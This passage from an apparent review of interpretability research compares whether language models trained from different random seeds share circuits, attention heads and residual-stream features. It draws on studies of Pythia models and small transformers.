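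| Model size | Overlap, same word frequency | Overlap, different word frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 160 million | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 410 million | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 1 billion | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.39 | 0.37 |

In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three extractions for the same word frequency. Yet when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on examples from another extraction, its accuracy averaged between 99% and 102% of its accuracy on examples from its own extraction.

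Connections found for only one frequency range improved accuracy on the other ranges by 81% to 97% as much as on their own range. This suggests that the models copy rare and common words in similar ways, despite the slightly lower overlap between frequency ranges. The method can detect real differences, since it did so in small transformers that used different components for two rules.

These results provide a baseline for comparing seeds, because they show that two circuits from a single model can overlap by only 0.4. The same overlap between circuits from two models would therefore not show that the models work differently, even if researchers could match their components perfectly. High overlap between lists of attention heads can also make models seem more alike than they are. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each component, including connections that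 the extraction discarded. In the Pythia models, this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points.

### Testing for a shared interpretation

One way around the ambiguity is to compare the whole range of networks that would share each model's interpretation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a test that does this without first working out what the interpretation is:

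1. Make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit. These changes should leave the model's method for the task intact.
2. Measure how different a model's internal activity is from that of its own variant, and from that of the other model. The difference is small if a linear formula can translate one set of activity into the other.
3. Repeat this n times in both directions, and let s be the number of comparisons, out of 2n, in which the model's own variant is at least as close.

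If the models share an interpretation, a model's own variant should be closer only about half the time. The score, called congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

With 100 rounds, there are 200 comparisons. Congruity is 1 if a model's own variant is closer in 100 of them, 0.4 if it is closer in 160, and 0 if it is closer in all 200.

Sun and Toneva first tried the method on transformers with known algorithms. The task was to check whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built six solutions by hand, four that sorted the list and two that counted, and generated 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same solution. It also reflected how closely related different solutions were, averaging 0.43 among the four sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

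They then studied language models that had to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Earlier researchers had found one circuit for this task in two GPT-2 models, released by OpenAI in 2019, and a different one in Pythia models of several sizes. Congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two. The high scores within families show that a model is not always closer to its own variants than to a separately trained model.

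The test depends on a circuit extracted beforehand, because Sun and Toneva need to know which components they can safely change. A poorly chosen circuit could distort the result. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in design and training data, so their internal activity could differ for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. Comparing copies of one model trained from different seeds would avoid this second problem, but Sun and Toneva compared only model families and sizes.

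### How far predictions agree

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the main resource for comparing seeds, a set of 50 Pythia training runs with ten seeds at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights). Each run used about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) over 143,000 steps and has 154 saved versions. The seed changed both the initial weights and the way the text was shuffled into batches, so comparing the runs cannot separate their effects.

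Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across the seeds of each size, but individual answers agreed much less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c),

where p is the share of questions on which two models agree and c is the share expected by chance. Agreement with the first seed peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and then settled near 0.5. If models choose each of four answers equally often, a κ of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5% of questions. Models this small get many questions wrong, and disagreement between two poor guesses says little about their mechanisms. The early peak is not impressive either, since van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models began by choosing the same incorrect answers.

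They also trained simple classifiers to read grammatical and other information from the models' internal activity. The classifiers improved at about the same point in training for every seed. This shows that the models acquired similar information at similar times, but they could have stored or used it differently.

Only two runs stood out, both of models with 410 million weights. Their loss rose suddenly during training, and they finished with unusually low accuracy. The statistics of their weights began to differ from those of normal runs well before their performance fell, but van der Wal and colleagues could not reliably predict a run's final performance from these statistics until about step 120,000.

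Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full set of probabilities that models assign to the next token. They used five of the ten seeds at each size and found four phases:

| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | All tokens about equally likely |
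| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Each token's overall frequency |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Tokens that depend on context |
| After 2,000 | Rises slowly in the larger models | Tokens that depend on longer context |

They measured how much two models disagree with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities the first and second models give to each token. It is zero when the models agree completely. The divergence can rise while both models become more accurate. Suppose both begin by giving two words a probability of 0.5 each. If the first model later gives the correct word 0.9 and the second gives it 0.6, both have improved, but the divergence has risen from 0 to 0.23.

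Larger models moved back toward agreement faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they began. Models trained from different seeds came to agree on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended up further apart than at the start.

The slow return to agreement began at about the time induction heads formed. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads stabilize training, but the learning rate was also changing early in training, and the timing alone does not show that the heads caused the return. Even models that agree in their predictions may not share a mechanism, since different circuits can give the same answers.

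### When and where attention heads form

When a mechanism appears during training varies less across seeds than where it appears in the model. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) tracked attention heads that focus on the previous token, which are one part of an induction circuit, in nine seeds each of the Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. For each head, Trott measured the average share of attention that a token gives to the one before it.

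In Pythia models of every size, strong previous-token heads appeared at around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens. The curves for two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their strongest heads paid more attention to the previous token. The timing is approximate because Pythia has no saved versions between steps 512 and 1,000, so two seeds whose heads formed at steps 550 and 950 would look the same.

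The position of the heads was less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, attention to the previous token was generally weaker in later layers. Trott measured only where the heads attended and did not remove them to see how predictions changed, so their role in each model is uncertain.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared all the attention heads in a much larger set of networks. They trained 24 designs with two, four or eight layers from 50 seeds each, and two versions of a 12-layer model the size of the smallest GPT-2 from five seeds each. They matched each head in one network to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another network. A head's stability is its average similarity to these matches.

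Stability was highest in early and late layers and lowest in the middle. In one eight-layer design, it fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers tended to be wider in deeper networks. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, most heads still matched a head at a similar depth, although heads in the middle layers often matched one in a neighboring layer.

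A score of 0.70 partly reflects agreement that all heads share, because the first token in an input can attend only to itself. With a two-token input, two heads score 0.5 even if the second token attends entirely to the first in one head and entirely to itself in the other. Longer inputs dilute this effect, which may partly explain why measured stability fell as inputs grew longer. Heads in the early and late layers also resembled one another more, which makes a good match easier to find there.

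Replacing Adam with AdamW made heads considerably more stable in the deeper networks, with almost no change in prediction quality. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. Both results fit the view that weight decay narrows the range of circuits that training finds, but Bali and colleagues did not vary the strength of the decay to test this.

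They also compared the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer keeps at each position and that every layer reads and adds to. It was more similar across seeds than the attention heads were. The two comparisons used different similarity measures, so their scores are not strictly comparable. Still, the result suggests that different sets of heads can produce similar information for later layers.

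In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied the development of a much smaller model, with three million weights and 16 attention heads in two layers. They made small random changes to the trained weights, favoring changes that kept the overall loss low. They then measured whether changes to a head that raised the overall loss also made a particular token less likely. If so, the head normally supports that prediction. They obtained 16 numbers for each token in its context, one per head.

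Wang and colleagues plotted the tokens so that those with similar numbers lay close together, and different types of token occupied different regions. Repeated sequences separated from the rest as the induction circuit formed. Spaces and line breaks formed another group, which led the researchers to a previously unknown structure for counting spaces. In all four seeds, the same types of token tended to appear in the same regions, and the plots developed similarly.

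Renumbering the heads would not change such a plot, so the plot can show similar roles even when different heads fill them. But 95% of the variation in the final model lay along a single direction, which reflects how much the heads support or oppose a token on average. Two models could therefore produce similar overall shapes even if their heads divided the work differently. The finer groups, such as the repeated sequences, are better evidence of shared mechanisms. In earlier work on the same four seeds, the method also identified the heads in the induction circuit.

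### The claim that seeds differ by a rotation

Two models can also store the same information along different directions in the residual stream. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) argues that this is the main difference between seeds, and that a single rotation is enough to translate between two models. McCann tested the idea on nine seeds of the 70-million-weight Pythia model and on a two-layer, 104,448-weight transformer trained on sequences of brackets.

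The test has three steps:

1. Run two seeds on the same text and record their residual streams as matrices X₁ and X₂, with one row for each token.
2. Find the rotation R that makes X₂R as close as possible to X₁. This is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem and has an exact solution.
3. Check whether a tool built for the first seed works on the rotated activity of the second.

The tool was a sparse autoencoder, which describes a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Its encoder computes from this activity which features are active. Its decoder has a direction for each feature and adds up the directions of the active features to reconstruct the activity. Explained variance measures reconstruction quality, with 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average.

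An autoencoder trained on one seed scored below zero on another without the rotation. The rotation raised the scores to between 0.85 and 0.99 on Pythia, within 0.025 of the autoencoder's scores on its own seed. This is good evidence that the two residual streams have nearly the same geometry.

McCann also found that the rotations looked completely random. For a rotation in d dimensions, the squared distance from no rotation at all is

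‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R).

The trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so with Pythia's 512 dimensions the distance should be about √1024 = 32, and the measured value was within 0.1% of this. But the rotation's apparent randomness is weak evidence that the seeds share features. Random initial weights favor no particular direction, so the best rotation between two models should look random whether or not they work in the same way. The evidence for shared features comes from the reconstruction scores.

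These results also show that feature similarity scores can be misleading. Researchers often compare two autoencoders by matching each decoder direction in one with the most similar direction in the other. By this measure, 98% of features had a match across seeds, with an average similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 on Pythia, even though the autoencoders failed when applied to each other's models.

The score does not depend on what makes a feature active. For example, one model might represent nouns, verbs, numbers and punctuation by arrows pointing up, right, down and left, and a second model might represent each category by the same arrow turned 90 degrees. Every arrow would have a perfect match, but the arrow for nouns in one model would match the arrow for a different category in the other.

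This can't be the whole explanation for the Pythia result. In 512 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among a few thousand others would normally have a similarity below 0.2, so a random rotation should have lowered the score instead of leaving it above 0.9. The score may have stayed high because the autoencoders started from the same random directions and training changed them little. Comparing the decoders with their starting values and training the autoencoders from different seeds would test this.

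Pythia models of this size trained from different seeds also don't compute the same function, since their answers and probabilities differ noticeably. McCann aligned the weights of bracket networks trained from different seeds, then used one network to predict how replacing each component's output would affect another. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.52 to 0.69, far below the threshold of 0.99 that McCann had set in advance. Two networks can therefore hold similar information in their residual streams while relying on different components to produce it.

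### Which levels agree

How much two seeds have in common depends on the level at which researchers compare them:

| Level | Agreement across seeds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ability | High, apart from occasional failed runs | Similar accuracy in 48 of 50 Pythia runs |
| Individual predictions | Moderate, and better in larger models | κ near 0.5; strongest agreement on common tokens |
| Timing | High, but measured coarsely | Previous-token heads at around step 1,000 |
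| Information in the residual stream | High after a rotation | Autoencoders transfer between 70-million-weight models |
| Layer | Partial | Heads match at similar depths, least clearly in the middle |
| Exact heads and connections | Low or hard to measure | Repeated extractions differ even within one model |

Some of the disagreement between seeds follows from symmetry. Attention heads within a layer are interchangeable, so the same function appears in the same numbered head across two seeds only by chance, much as different runs of modular addition end up with different frequencies. Layers are not interchangeable, because each one takes the output of earlier layers as input. Variation between seeds in whether a head forms in layer 3 or layer 4 of the smallest Pythia model is therefore more informative about training, which seems able to produce the same kind of head in at least two places.

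So far, the evidence for language models fits weak universality better than strong universality, because the same kinds of component recur but their arrangement varies. Even weak universality has rarely been tested directly, since most of these studies compared attention patterns, predictions or stored information rather than the effect of removing the same circuit from models trained from different seeds. Models from different seeds could also have similar accuracy and still differ in the way they did on question formation.

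Direct evidence about mechanisms also comes only from small models. The largest Pythia model with ten public seeds has 410 million weights. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten models with seven billion weights, but its developers have not released it. Most developers do not release several seeds of a model, and training the largest models repeatedly would be very expensive. More seeds alone would not be enough, because extracted circuits also tended to become less repeatable as the Pythia models grew. Researchers would need to extract circuits several times from each seed to distinguish differences between models from differences between extractions.
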